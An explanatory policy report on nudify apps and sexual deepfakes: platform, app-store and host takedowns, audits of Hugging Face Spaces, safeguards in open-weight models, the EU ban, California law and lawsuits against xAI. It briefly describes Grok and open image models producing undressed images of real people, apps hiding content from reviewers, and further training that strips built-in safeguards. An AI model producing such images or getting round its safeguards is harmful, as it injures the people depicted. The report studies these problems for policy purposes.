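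Patane's findings help explain why Meta's efforts achieved so little. Operators advertised the same service through many Facebook pages and several web addresses with slightly different spellings. On X, about 45,000 accounts, very likely automated, had promoted a single service since April 2025. An operator who works this way loses very little when a platform deletes one page.

Australia's eSafety Commissioner got further with a formal warning. In September 2025 it warned a British-based company, whose nudify sites had about 100,000 Australian visitors a month, that it could face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. By late November the company had blocked Australian users. It could still serve users elsewhere, so people abroad, and Australians who knew how to disguise their location, could still use the sites to make images of Australians.

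The British government decided to outlaw the tools themselves. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* pointed out that neither Britain nor the United States had explicitly banned distributing tools for making sexual deepfakes. By then, ministers had proposed in their Crime and Policing Bill to make it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI tool designed to produce CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison. In December 2025 they announced a ban on nudification tools as well.

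Criminalising possession of a tool matters particularly for open weights. If police seize a computer and find an adapter trained to produce CSAM, they can charge the owner even if he has deleted every image, without having to show that he ever ran it. But they must already have a reason to seize the computer. The word "designed" also limits the offence to specialised tools such as adapters, as it does in Tennessee's law.

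### The app stores

Apple and Google control what most people can install on a phone. Both already prohibited nudify apps, but researchers kept finding them. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that researchers found 38 early in 2026, with a combined 483 million downloads. In July, Chiu sent both companies letters about 13 apps, accusing the companies of "aiding and abetting" the abuse, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*. He gave them 28 days to explain how they would comply. Otherwise, the city could seek at least $25,000 per violation.

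Chiu told the companies to remove 13 apps, stop processing payments for the developers, and hold regular reviews so that replacements would not appear. Google told TechSpot that it had removed all five Android apps he had identified and had suspended hundreds of others with such features. Apple said it had removed three apps and was closing their developers' accounts.

Three months later, many nudify apps were still available. For *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, created four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old American boy, two with Apple and two with Google, and turned on parental controls for one of each pair. It searched each store for 14 terms and tested the first 15 apps that each search returned, using AI-generated pictures of fictional women. Google blocked four of the search terms and Apple blocked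 five, but the others led to 135 apps that could undress a person in a picture or put her in a sexual video. Parental controls made little difference because both stores base age ratings on what developers tell them. Both companies also showed the boy's accounts advertisements for nudify apps.

The group reports that the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. Many of the apps also edit ordinary photographs or make ordinary videos, and the totals include everyone who installed them for any purpose. The totals therefore don't show how many people used the apps to make fake nudes, which could be a small share of users.

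Apple changed its rules three days after the group asked for comment. Moon (2026) reported the change on 17 October in *Apple updates App Store rules*. The guidelines now name non-consensual intimate imagery and are stricter about hidden features. Apple acknowledged in the same announcement that it had long banned nudify apps. Tsai (2026), a Mac developer who follows the App Store closely, found it telling that Apple responded by strengthening a rule that developers were already breaking (*Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*).

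A WIRED investigation that Tsai quotes shows why the rule is hard to enforce. Matt Burgess found a network of more than 400 apps and web domains that posed as language courses, workout coaches and similar services. When someone opened one of the apps, the developer's server determined whether they saw the innocent version or a menu of sexual deepfakes, some depicting rape. People who had clicked an ad on a Meta platform seemed more likely to get the menu. An Apple employee who checked an app before approving it could therefore have seen only the innocent version.

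The operators had been publishing apps for about a year, at times dozens a week. Gangwar writes that the researchers traced the apps to Chinese developers and to KeLing Technology, a Hong Kong company. Apple removed 19 of them, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

Tsai concludes that Apple can only catch this kind of deception after it approves an app. That seems right, but Apple and Google could do a good deal at that point. The network took payments through Apple Pay and Google Pay, so both companies had a financial record of the apps people were paying for. They could also open apps through the advertisements, as the investigators did.

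Stricter enforcement can also harm honest developers. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's app review, complains that the company now closes developers' accounts for dishonesty without telling them which app or behaviour it means. An honest developer could lose every app he owns this way, and counts of removed nudify apps would not include that harm.

### Civitai and the payment firms

Model hosts have a different problem, since the files they store do nothing until someone runs them. Most of the deepfake variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted were on Civitai, where uploads rose sharply after August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open image model that people could adapt cheaply. Users added almost 2,400 variants there in December 2024 alone. In a narrower search of popular Stable Diffusion and Flux variants, Hawkins and colleagues found 1,884 deepfake variants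 on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face.

Civitai's rules help to explain the difference. The site prohibited sexual pictures of real people, including sample pictures used to advertise models, but it allowed models that could make them, so an uploader could comply by choosing modest samples. Civitai enforced other rules much better. It had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making CSAM, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for producing photorealistic children.

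The trade also depended on relatively few people. The celebrity variants came from 2,804 users, about half of whom had uploaded one variant each, while one user had uploaded 975. Civitai could have slowed the supply considerably by closing the accounts of its busiest uploaders, without examining every file.

After its payment firms objected to being associated with such material, Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people. It then deleted at least 50,000 such models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The firms' pressure worked within weeks and without a court order, after years of criticism had failed. But nobody elected these firms to decide what an image site may host, and the ban also removed models that people could use to mock politicians, including two of Vladimir Putin.

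Users had started to organise before the ban took effect. Hundreds of them joined a Discord channel, downloaded models from Civitai and uploaded them to Hugging Face under meaningless names. A reporter at 404 Media matched more than 5,000 files there against a list of deleted models that two researchers at the University of Zurich had compiled. That is about a tenth of what Civitai deleted, but the reporter counted only the copies he could find on Hugging Face.

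Hugging Face was slow to respond when the publication Transformer sent it a list of offending models in July 2025. The company removed some but left several online. It also left the busiest uploaders' accounts open, although only a few people seemed to have moved most of the collection there. Transformer then found many more offending models from the same accounts. If the company acts only on links that journalists send it, closing accounts would reduce the harm and save it work.

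### What AI Forensics found on Hugging Face

AI Forensics' audit, published a year later, focused on Spaces, which run on Hugging Face's service and need no download. It examined whether Spaces have safeguards, whether the models behind them undress people when prompted, and what visitors request.

To check for safeguards, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories on 25 June 2026 and had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the source code of the nearly 500 that produce images or videos. About 3% checked the finished picture for explicit content, and none checked the request or the uploaded photograph. These figures cover only the Spaces' own code, so the model or an outside service might still provide some protection.

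The second test partly fills that gap. AI Forensics gave nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces the same AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and asked each once, in plain words, for a topless version. Seven produced one. The test was small, but the researchers used no tricks to get round refusals, and a more persistent user would probably succeed more often.

For the third test the researchers opened image-editing Spaces of their own. These looked functional but produced no pictures. They recorded each request and returned an error message. In one week they received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages, which another language model, Google's Gemma 4, sorted by type. The researchers checked a sample of its answers by hand. The percentages they published work out roughly as follows:

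| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | | 1,081 |
| Sexual | 73% of all submissions | 789 |
| Sexual, and about undressing or sexualising the person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| The same, where that person was a woman | 95% of the row above | 622 |
| Sexual, and about a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| About a recognisable person | 3.6% of all submissions | 39 |

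The researchers call 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. That may be too confident, since repeated attempts by the same people could have inflated the figure. Someone who wants a fake nude and gets an error message may try again in different words, and each attempt counts separately, while someone who wants to remove a background has dozens of other free tools. The researchers rightly protected visitors by storing no accounts or internet addresses, but this means nobody can tell how many people sent the 1,081 requests.

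AI Forensics also could not tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people, as some may have been AI-generated. But if half of the undressing requests were repeats and half of the rest involved invented people, more than 160 would remain from one week on a handful of unadvertised Spaces. The small number of recognisable people is consistent with Cui and colleagues' finding that most targets on 4chan were private individuals.

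### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted and told WIRED it was working on the problem. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Hassan questioned the company's claim that it could not filter the whole site. She also asked how many tools it had identified as capable of making NCII, how many it had removed, and how a victim could report one, and set a deadline of 20 August 2026.

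The technical objection is partly fair. Hugging Face hosts about 1.5 million Spaces, written by many different people, and a filter on every request would have to work with all of them. But the company could test the Spaces instead of reading every request. On 5 August AI Forensics reported that it had built a prototype that automatically tries each app and flags those that can produce NCII, and that it had run the prototype on Hugging Face. If a small research group could build this within about a week of publishing its report, it is hard to believe that a company worth billions could not.

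Hugging Face has also published a filter that developers can add to their own Spaces. *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1* describes a small language model that reads a request to edit a picture and estimates the risk that the edit would sexualise the person shown. It scored about 0.92 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but its makers tested it on examples similar to its training data and expect different results from real requests.

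It reads only the text, so it cannot detect whether the photograph shows a child. It was trained mainly on English, but the requests to AI Forensics came in 33 languages. It also protects only the Spaces whose creators choose to install it, and its page recorded 28 downloads in a month. The company designed it as a light first step that any developer could run, and it seems sensible for that purpose. Some developers may soon have a stronger reason to use it, because the EU's ban on nudify systems began to apply on 2 December 2026 and California has passed a law that places duties on model hosts.

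### Where the abuse went after each closure

Nobody has followed the same users before and after a closure, so the evidence on displacement comes from web traffic, advertisements and forum posts. It is better for some closures than for others:

| Closure | What moved, and where | Did total use fall? |
|---|---|---|
| MrDeepFakes, May 2025 | Posts and requests moved to other forums | Activity rose on three forums that researchers studied |
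| San Francisco's suit, from August 2024 | Some visitors probably went to other nudify sites | Traffic to ten leading sites rose slightly during 2025 |
| Meta's action on advertisements, June 2025 | Advertisers returned with new pages and addresses | The advertisements continued in the thousands |
| Australia's warning, September 2025 | The company kept its customers elsewhere | Unknown |
| Civitai's ban, May 2025 | At least 5,000 files moved to Hugging Face | Unknown, though the files became harder to find |
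| App removals, 2026 | Researchers went on finding similar apps | Unknown |

The clearest evidence comes from the closure of MrDeepFakes. The site told visitors that an essential service provider had withdrawn permanently, so one firm's decision was enough to close it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* compared sexual deepfakes with other kinds of pornography on three forums around that time. Sharing and requests for deepfakes rose, as did the number of new contributors on some forums. Congress had passed the Take It Down Act a few days before the closure, so the study could not separate the effects of the two events, but neither seems to have reduced overall deepfake activity on those forums.

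Later closures have not yet received the same scrutiny. Cole (2026), in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, reports that the Manhattan district attorney seized 12 sites in September that held sexual fakes of about 1,200 people. CFAKE, one of the domains that federal authorities seized in June, had 200,000 user accounts and 4 million views a month, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). These sites published images, so closing them removed an audience for the fakes but not the tools people use to make them.

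Indicator's figures suggest that visitors to closed nudify sites moved to others. Ten leading sites together had over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, so the closures did not visibly reduce traffic during those months. Clothoff, one of the ten, had 1.98 million visits to its main address in October, more than twice that address's monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Some of the extra visitors may have come from sites that Chiu had closed.

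Measured from an earlier starting point, leading nudify sites may have lost about half their traffic in a little over a year. The 16 sites in San Francisco's complaint had over 200 million visits in six months, or about 2 million a month each. The ten sites that Indicator tracked in October 2025 averaged about 1 million. The comparison is rough, because the two lists differ and the figures may come from different measuring services, but it is still the best sign that suing the sites reduced their use.

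Fewer visits to nudify sites need not mean fewer fake nudes, because by the end of 2025 people could use phone apps or Grok instead. Surveys of potential victims would be a better measure than web traffic. Mantzarlis cites a survey, commissioned by UNICEF, which estimated that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been the target of a sexual deepfake. If UNICEF repeated the survey every year, governments could see whether closures helped, even if people had moved to other tools.

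### Hosted tools and downloaded files

Much depends on where a tool runs. The companies in this chain can switch off some tools completely, while for others they can only stop new people from getting them:

| Tool | Where it runs | Who can switch it off | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudify website | The operator's server | The operator, the hosting company or, in effect, the domain registrar | The operator's copy of the model, ready for a new address |
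| Phone app | Usually the developer's server | The developer or its hosting company | The app on people's phones, even after the store removes it |
| Hugging Face Space | Hugging Face's service | Hugging Face | The model, if others can still download it |
| Downloaded model and adapter | The user's own computer | Only the user | Every copy |

Phone apps fall between the two kinds. When Apple and Google removed apps after the Tech Transparency Project's investigation, the copies on the project's test phones kept working. The removal stopped new downloads but didn't affect the developer's server, which did most of the processing. Stopping existing users therefore requires finding the company that hosts the server, just as Chiu had to find the companies behind the websites.

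Because the weights are open, an operator who loses a domain can put the same model behind another one the same day. If the site had depended on a closed model, the model's developer could have cancelled the operator's account, and the operator would have needed a new model as well as a new domain. Chiu's lawyers argued in their complaint, quoted by KQED, that developers may add safeguards to new releases but that earlier releases, and versions trained on pornography, "continue to circulate online".

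For ordinary users, though, hosted tools still matter most. AI Forensics notes that people usually make these images through cloud services instead of on their own machines. Those services are the part of the trade that hosts, registrars and payment firms can act against. If Hugging Face switched off every Space that undresses people, someone without a powerful computer could not just download the model and run it. He would have to find another service, though advertisements on Facebook and X would make that easy.

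Civitai's deletion did not affect the millions of downloads already made or the copies users had moved elsewhere, but it made the models harder for newcomers to find. Someone who could once type a woman's name into Civitai's search box and download a model of her now has to know which community to ask.

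## Can developers be held responsible, and do their safeguards last?

Hosts and app stores can make a model harder to get, but its developer decides what it can do when somebody runs it. The developer can correct a mistake later only if it kept the weights private.

### What xAI could change in Grok

Misuse of Grok peaked in early January 2026, when one researcher counted 7,751 sexualised images in an hour, according to Kamachee and colleagues. On 9 January X limited image requests in public replies to paying subscribers. Five days later it announced that no one on X, including paying subscribers, could use Grok to edit pictures of real people to put them in bikinis or similar clothing. It also promised to block such images in countries where they are illegal.

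These changes did not end the abuse, as Fontana and colleagues' findings from February and March show. But the company made the changes within a week, and nobody had to install anything.

xAI later changed Grok for a single state, Minnesota, whose ban on nudify services took effect on 1 August 2026 with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. According to *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026), xAI says it disabled nudification for users in the state, added location-based restrictions to Grok's image tool, and increased its moderation of image-editing requests from Minnesota by more than 10%. xAI's own rules already prohibited undressing real people, so the law mostly led the company to enforce an existing rule. The increase also suggests that similar requests were still succeeding in other states.

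Stability AI cannot change the copies of Stable Diffusion 1 that people have already downloaded, so any duty to change what an open model does has to take effect before release.

### Who could sue under a licence

Many developers publish their weights with a licence that restricts use. Stable Diffusion 1 came with a "responsible AI" licence, which lets anyone run and modify the model but forbids uses such as harassing people, exploiting minors and breaking the law. Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same restrictions. The licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but nobody can do that to a file on someone else's computer.

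A licence is an agreement between the developer and the person who obtains the model, so normally only the developer can sue over a breach. A woman shown in a fake nude is not a party to the licence, and courts usually let outsiders enforce an agreement only if the parties meant to give them that right.

The developer would also struggle to enforce its licence against a user. It would first have to find the user, without police powers. Damages for breach of contract compensate the claimant's own losses, and a fake nude costs the developer almost nothing. Copyright offers stronger remedies, but it is unclear whether it protects weights at all, because a training program produces them, not a person. Someone who got the file from a friend may never have accepted the licence.

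No developer seems to have publicly sued a user for making NCII with an open model. The closest case involves a hosted model. In late 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer keys to get into its image service, bypassed the safeguards and sold access to others, some of whom made sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft could trace the group partly because the images came from its own servers, and it also had a business reason to sue because the group was stealing a paid service.

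Licences still have some uses. A host can cite one when it deletes a model, and an established company will probably avoid breaking one. A licence that forbids NCII also shows that the developer foresaw the problem, which could help a victim who sues the developer. Alibaba avoided that risk by releasing its Wan 2.x video models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses, but this also means it could not sue an abuser for breach.

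### What happened after open and closed releases

Kamachee and colleagues' comparison of DALL-E 2 with Stable Diffusion is the usual evidence that release decisions matter, but the two models differed in more than their openness. OpenAI said it had removed explicit pictures from DALL-E 2's training data and had hired outside testers to look for problems. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 1 on loosely filtered web data that contained pornography, and did not report testing it for NCII. So we can't tell from the comparison how much of the abuse came from the open weights and how much from the training data.

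Stability AI then ran something closer to an experiment. In November 2022 it released Stable Diffusion 2.0, also with open weights, after filtering adult content out of the training data. Kamachee and colleagues counted what people later shared on Civitai for each generation of the model:

| On Civitai | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results for three explicit search terms | More than 179,345 | 128 | About 1,400 times |
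| Explicit model variants | 37,075 | 186 | 199 times |
| Explicit variants for every 100 others | 49 | 20 | About 2.5 times |

The first two rows overstate the effect of filtering. The last two imply that people also made about 80 times more *non-explicit* variants of version 1 than of version 2, so most of the 199-fold gap in explicit variants reflects how little people used version 2 at all. After adjusting for that, filtering is associated with a drop of a little more than half in explicit variants. This adjustment may understate the effect, because some users dropped version 2 because it couldn't make explicit pictures. Others complained that it was bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists, which is a separate matter. The true effect probably lies between the two figures, but these data can't show where.

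For video, Kamachee and colleagues started with ten open model families that each had more than 10,000 downloads on Hugging Face in the month before 8 October 2025. They searched for each name in six Reddit forums, three of them sexual, and on Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models. They then compared each family's share of the explicit results with its share of the rest. For Wan 2.x:

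| Where they searched | Share of explicit results | Share of other results | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 40% | 16% | 2.5 |
| Model variants on Civitai and the archive | 62% | 41% | 1.5 |
| Videos on Civitai | 94% | 91% | 1.04 |

Wan 2.x accounted for 94% of the explicit videos that the search found on Civitai, but it also accounted for nearly all the videos of any kind, so the figure shows little more than its popularity there. The Reddit figures are better evidence that people chose Wan specifically for sexual material. Stable Video Diffusion had an even larger share of the explicit results on Reddit, at 46%, although its licence discusses NCII for at least a paragraph and Wan's does not mention it. Together the two families made up about 86% of the explicit results, so on this evidence the wording of the licence made no visible difference.

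A larger weakness in the design is that Kamachee and colleagues did not search for NCII itself, for legal and ethical reasons, and assumed that a model popular for sexual content in general would also be popular for NCII. They mention that some sexual videos are cartoons, though none of the ten families seemed to lean towards those. A realistic video may also show an invented person or a consenting adult, so a model could dominate lawful sexual content without dominating NCII. The assumption is plausible, since a tool that makes convincing sexual videos of invented people can usually do the same from a photograph of a real person, but the 62% figure doesn't measure Wan's share of abusive videos.

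### Safeguards that stay in the file

Users who download a model can run it without any external filters, so only safeguards built into the model itself can last. The main ones are filtering the training data and training the model further to suppress an ability.

The quality of filtering varies widely. In its report on Wan 2.1, Alibaba says it scored all its training data for explicit content and filtered out what was inappropriate, but it gives no threshold and doesn't say how much material was left. Wan became popular for making sexual videos, so the filter can't have been a strong barrier. Kamachee and colleagues asked Alibaba for details and got no reply. Of the ten developers they contacted, only the makers of CogVideoX answered, briefly.

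Filters can also remove too much. About two weeks after version 2.0, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a looser filter, because the earlier one had also removed many harmless pictures of people. A developer that sells medical or fashion tools has good reason to worry about this, and a duty to filter that did not specify how much would probably produce filters like Alibaba's.

Among the methods that act after training, the best result in Kamachee and colleagues' survey comes from Abdalla and colleagues (2025). Their method kept an image model from relearning explicit content through as many as 2,500 steps of further training on it, while the model could still learn harmless subjects. Filtering the training data can last longer. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed material on dangerous biology before training text models, and the models resisted 10,000 steps of further training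 meant to teach it. Most methods fail much sooner than these two under further training.

These numbers measure how much work one attacker has to do before others can download the altered model. Such a barrier therefore delays abuse, and it may leave the altered model worse than one that learned explicit content from the start, but it does not permanently protect any particular person.

Older models also limit the benefit of safeguards. Users who disliked Stable Diffusion 2.0 went back to version 1, which was still available. A safeguard on a new model matters most when the model is much better than its unprotected predecessors, because otherwise abusers can keep using the old ones. Unprotected still-image models were already good by 2024, so most of the benefit may now lie in video, where realism is improving quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks CSAM, found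 3,440 realistic AI-generated CSAM videos in 2025, compared with 13 the year before.

Few developers have adopted even the easy measures. Stan (2026) points out in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT generally refuse the kind of plain request that most of the open models in AI Forensics' test obeyed. People have found ways around those refusals too, but Google and OpenAI can fix the gaps as they learn of them.

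### What the EU now prohibits

The EU's ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and is the broadest attempt so far to put this responsibility on whoever supplies a system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban to the AI Act, covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent. It also covers systems that produce CSAM. A company may not put such a system on the market if either of these is true:

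- Making such material is the system's intended purpose, as with a nudify app.
- Making it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

General-purpose image models come under the safeguards rule. The regulation treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. Its list of examples looks quite different once the weights are public:

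| Safeguard | On the company's own servers | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the training data | Works | Stays, though further training can weaken it |
| Training the model to refuse | Works | Stays, though further training can weaken it |
| Filters on requests and results | Work | The user can leave them out |
| Usage restrictions | The company can close an account | They are only terms in a licence |
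| Detecting abuse and handling complaints | Works | The company sees nothing |

An open developer therefore has to rely on the first two rows. The regulation makes some allowance for this. After a safeguard fails, the developer must take only the corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the text names open-source releases as an example. Only companies that keep effective control, such as those that run a website, are expected to monitor for misuse.

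AlgorithmWatch (2026), a research and advocacy group, had asked for something similar, arguing that open-source developers should not be held responsible for what others do with their systems if they take suitable precautions and the systems do not explicitly facilitate sexual deepfakes. Otherwise, it warned, the rules would hamper independent research and leave the market to the few companies that already dominate it. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, explains the other half of the compromise, under which someone who deliberately removes an open model's safeguards counts as the maker of a new system and is liable for it. That seems fair, but people who do this usually upload the result under a pseudonym, which could make the rule hard to enforce.

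### How far the EU ban reaches

Which open image models the ban covers depends largely on how regulators interpret "significant technical modification". A developer whose model cannot undress anyone until a user adds an adapter could argue that the adapter is such a modification. But the user only has to load it from a menu, because someone else has already done the technical work. Almost no open image model escapes the ban if regulators judge the modification by what a typical user has to do, but many could if regulators judge it by how the altered model differs from the original.

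The AI Act treats a model as a component, which becomes an AI system only when someone adds other parts, such as an interface. A developer that publishes only the weights might argue that it has supplied no system, and that the ban applies to whoever built the website. If accepted, this argument would leave a large gap in the ban, and the guidelines would be the natural place to close it. The European Commission is consulting on a draft of them until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

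On paper, EU rules cover foreign developers who offer AI services to people in the EU, and national authorities can pull a product from the market (Euronews, 2026). A company the size of Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Europe, has reason to take that seriously.

Models that have already been released are a harder case. The regulation gives existing systems extra time to meet some other duties, but the ban applies to them from 2 December. A company running a service must fix it or stop offering it in the EU. The developer of a model from 2022 can take down its own listing, and a regulator could ask a host to do the same. But the ban concerns putting a system on the market, and the developer could reply that it did so years before the rule existed. Nothing in the text obliges the developer to correct copies on other people's computers, which would be impossible.

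The ban on use does not cover those copies either. It applies to "deployers", a term the AI Act defines to exclude people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. If the student from the earlier example lives in Germany, the ban does not apply to him, although other laws may.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that for small and medium-sized companies the limit is whichever is *lower*. A nudify operator with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most €140,000. Fines are a much greater threat to a large model developer than to small firms whose only business is making fake nudes, and for those firms the order to stop matters more than the fine.

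### The first days of enforcement

On the morning the EU ban began, nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still available in Germany and Italy. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a person. None rejected the picture because of what it showed, eight began undressing the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Most sites seemed to rely on a box where users declare that they have consent. It is too early to judge the law from one morning, but the companies had known the date since July.

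The sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026 and more than 38 million worldwide. The ten leading sites a year earlier had about 10 million. The two lists may differ, but the increase is large, so the apparent fall in traffic after San Francisco's lawsuit probably did not last.

Mantzarlis also found that at least two of the sites send photographs to a model they label as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Direct evidence of which model a commercial nudify site uses is rare. The label could be wrong, and two sites do not show how common the practice is. If the label is right, the ban plainly covers the sites, because their purpose is to undress people. Whether the ban also covers Alibaba depends on the adequacy of the company's safeguards and on how regulators settle the questions about modification and systems.

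National authorities do most of the enforcing. Germany's, the Federal Network Agency, has received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties, Köver reports. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The Commission's AI Office supervises AI built into the largest platforms, so it would handle a case about Grok on X.

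Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that the Commission has also questioned Google, Apple and Meta about how nudification apps reach people. Mantzarlis argues that regulators will need to see how the sites process pictures, or have a lawful way to test them with real photographs donated for the purpose. An AI-generated test picture can't show whether a site would stop someone who uploads a stranger's photograph.

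### California's labels and its duty on hosts

California's law is narrower and regulates how the origin of generated media is recorded. The AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and amended in 2025, applies to makers of generative systems that have more than a million monthly users and are available in California. Since August 2026, they have had to embed a hidden label naming the company and the system in the images, video and audio their systems produce, and to offer a free tool that detects it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

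A label could help police and victims establish which system made a fake nude, though it does not prevent the picture from being made. However, the people most likely to abuse an open model are also the most likely to use a version that adds no label.

The original act dealt with this through licences. A company that licenses its system must require licensees to keep the labelling function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that someone has removed it. If the company hosts the model, it can enforce this by switching off access. A former licensee with open weights still has the file and can keep running the model, even if the company has complied fully.

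The 2025 amendment adds a duty that is easier to enforce when weights are open. From 1 January 2027, a site that lets Californians download a generative system's code or weights may not knowingly offer a system that does not add the required labels. Because the duty falls on the host, it avoids the problem of enforcing the law against a foreign developer. It also applies to old models, since a host offers a 2022 model again each time someone downloads it. It does not affect copies people already have.

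The word "knowingly" gives hosts some protection, which they may need. The software around a model often adds the label, so a host with only the weights may be unable to tell whether the pictures will have one. Developers can also build a mark into the weights, but further training can weaken it, as it can other safeguards. A cautious host might remove small research models that never had a label, which would burden hobbyists and universities more than Alibaba.

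The EU has a similar labelling duty. It applies to the companies that provide the systems and has no equivalent of California's rule for download sites. The grace period for older systems ended the day the nudify ban began.

### Suing the developer

Victims can sue developers themselves without waiting for a regulator. In January 2026, Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued xAI in New York over sexual images of her that users had made with Grok. She claims that Grok is a dangerously designed product. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of use required her to bring any claim there. In March, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in California, alleging that a man had used an app that relied on Grok to make sexual images from their photographs.

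In a design-defect claim, the victim usually has to show that the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design that would have prevented or reduced the harm. This approach suits Grok well because other companies' chatbots refused such requests at the time, and xAI itself blocked many of them within days. American courts generally do not let a victim use a later repair to prove that the earlier product was defective, but she may use it to show that the repair was possible if the company denies it. xAI's likely defences include Section 230, which is weaker when the company's own model made the picture.

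Against the developer of an open model, the same claim runs into extra difficulties:

1. The victim must show which model made the picture. The home user's computer may hold the answer, but a site operator can conceal it.
2. The developer will say that someone else altered the model after release. This defence often succeeds when the alteration was substantial, and less often when the developer could easily have foreseen it.
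3. A court has to accept that weights, which many developers give away, are a product at all.

One good piece of evidence against Stability AI is that it released a filtered open model three months after the unfiltered one, which suggests that a safer design was possible in 2022. Stability AI could answer that the filtered model was also worse at harmless tasks, so a jury would have to decide whether the added safety justified that loss. The model's age is less of an obstacle here than under the EU ban, because the time limit for suing normally runs from the injury. A woman depicted in a fake that appears in 2026 can sue over a model from 2022, at least until the longer deadlines that some states set for old products expire. But a court would probably judge the design by what developers knew in 2022. Much more is known now, so the same suit would be considerably stronger against a developer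 who released an unfiltered model in 2026.

Arkansas's law takes the same approach, but the attorney general brings the suit. Because the law explicitly covers developers of image technology, it avoids the argument over whether weights are a product. A suit still depends on a particular abusive image, whereas under the EU's rule a regulator can test a model and act before anyone has misused it.

A lawsuit against a foreign developer helps the claimant only if they can collect on the judgment. An American court would first have to decide that publishing weights on an American host gives it jurisdiction over the developer. If it did, collecting from Alibaba would be easier than collecting from the shell companies San Francisco pursued through Estonia, because Alibaba's shares trade in New York and it does business in the United States. A claimant would have no way to collect from a developer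 known only by a username.

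## Do election deepfake laws and bans on undressing tools survive free-speech challenges?

A court can block a law even when the police could easily find everyone who breaks it. In the United States, courts usually do this under the First Amendment, which protects political speech most strongly, including much false political speech. States that tried to ban deepfakes of candidates were the first to face First Amendment challenges, and Minnesota faced one again in 2026, when it banned tools that undress people in photographs.

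### What the state election laws forbid

By the end of 2025, about 28 states had laws on AI-made or deceptively altered media in election campaigns. Texas passed the first in 2019, and most of the others followed after 2022. Most of these laws let people publish a deepfake of a candidate if they label it. A few states, including Texas and Minnesota, make publication a crime.

South Dakota's 2025 law is one of the milder election deepfake laws. It requires labels, exempts broadcasters, newspapers and websites from liability, and carries a penalty of up to a year in prison, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk's X lawsuit alleges Minnesota's 'deepfake' ban censors free speech*. California passed two stricter laws in September 2024. AB 2839 applied to people who distribute deceptive election material with malice, and its window, given in Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*,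 was unusually long. AB 2655 applied to large platforms.

| Law | What it requires | When it applies | Who must obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2019 | No deceptive video meant to injure a candidate or sway the result | 30 days before an election | Whoever makes and publishes it |
| Minnesota, 2023 | No realistic deepfake, made without the person's consent, that is meant to hurt a candidate or sway the result | From 90 days before a party convention, and once absentee voting starts | Anyone who spreads it |
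| California AB 2839 | No materially deceptive election communication | 120 days before an election, and in some cases 60 days after | People, committees and other organisations |
| California AB 2655 | Blocking or labelling deceptive posts about candidates | Close to an election | Large platforms |
| South Dakota, 2025 | A label | 90 days before an election | Whoever distributes it, with exemptions for the media |

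A first offence under Minnesota's election deepfake law carries up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, and a convicted candidate can lose the nomination or the office.

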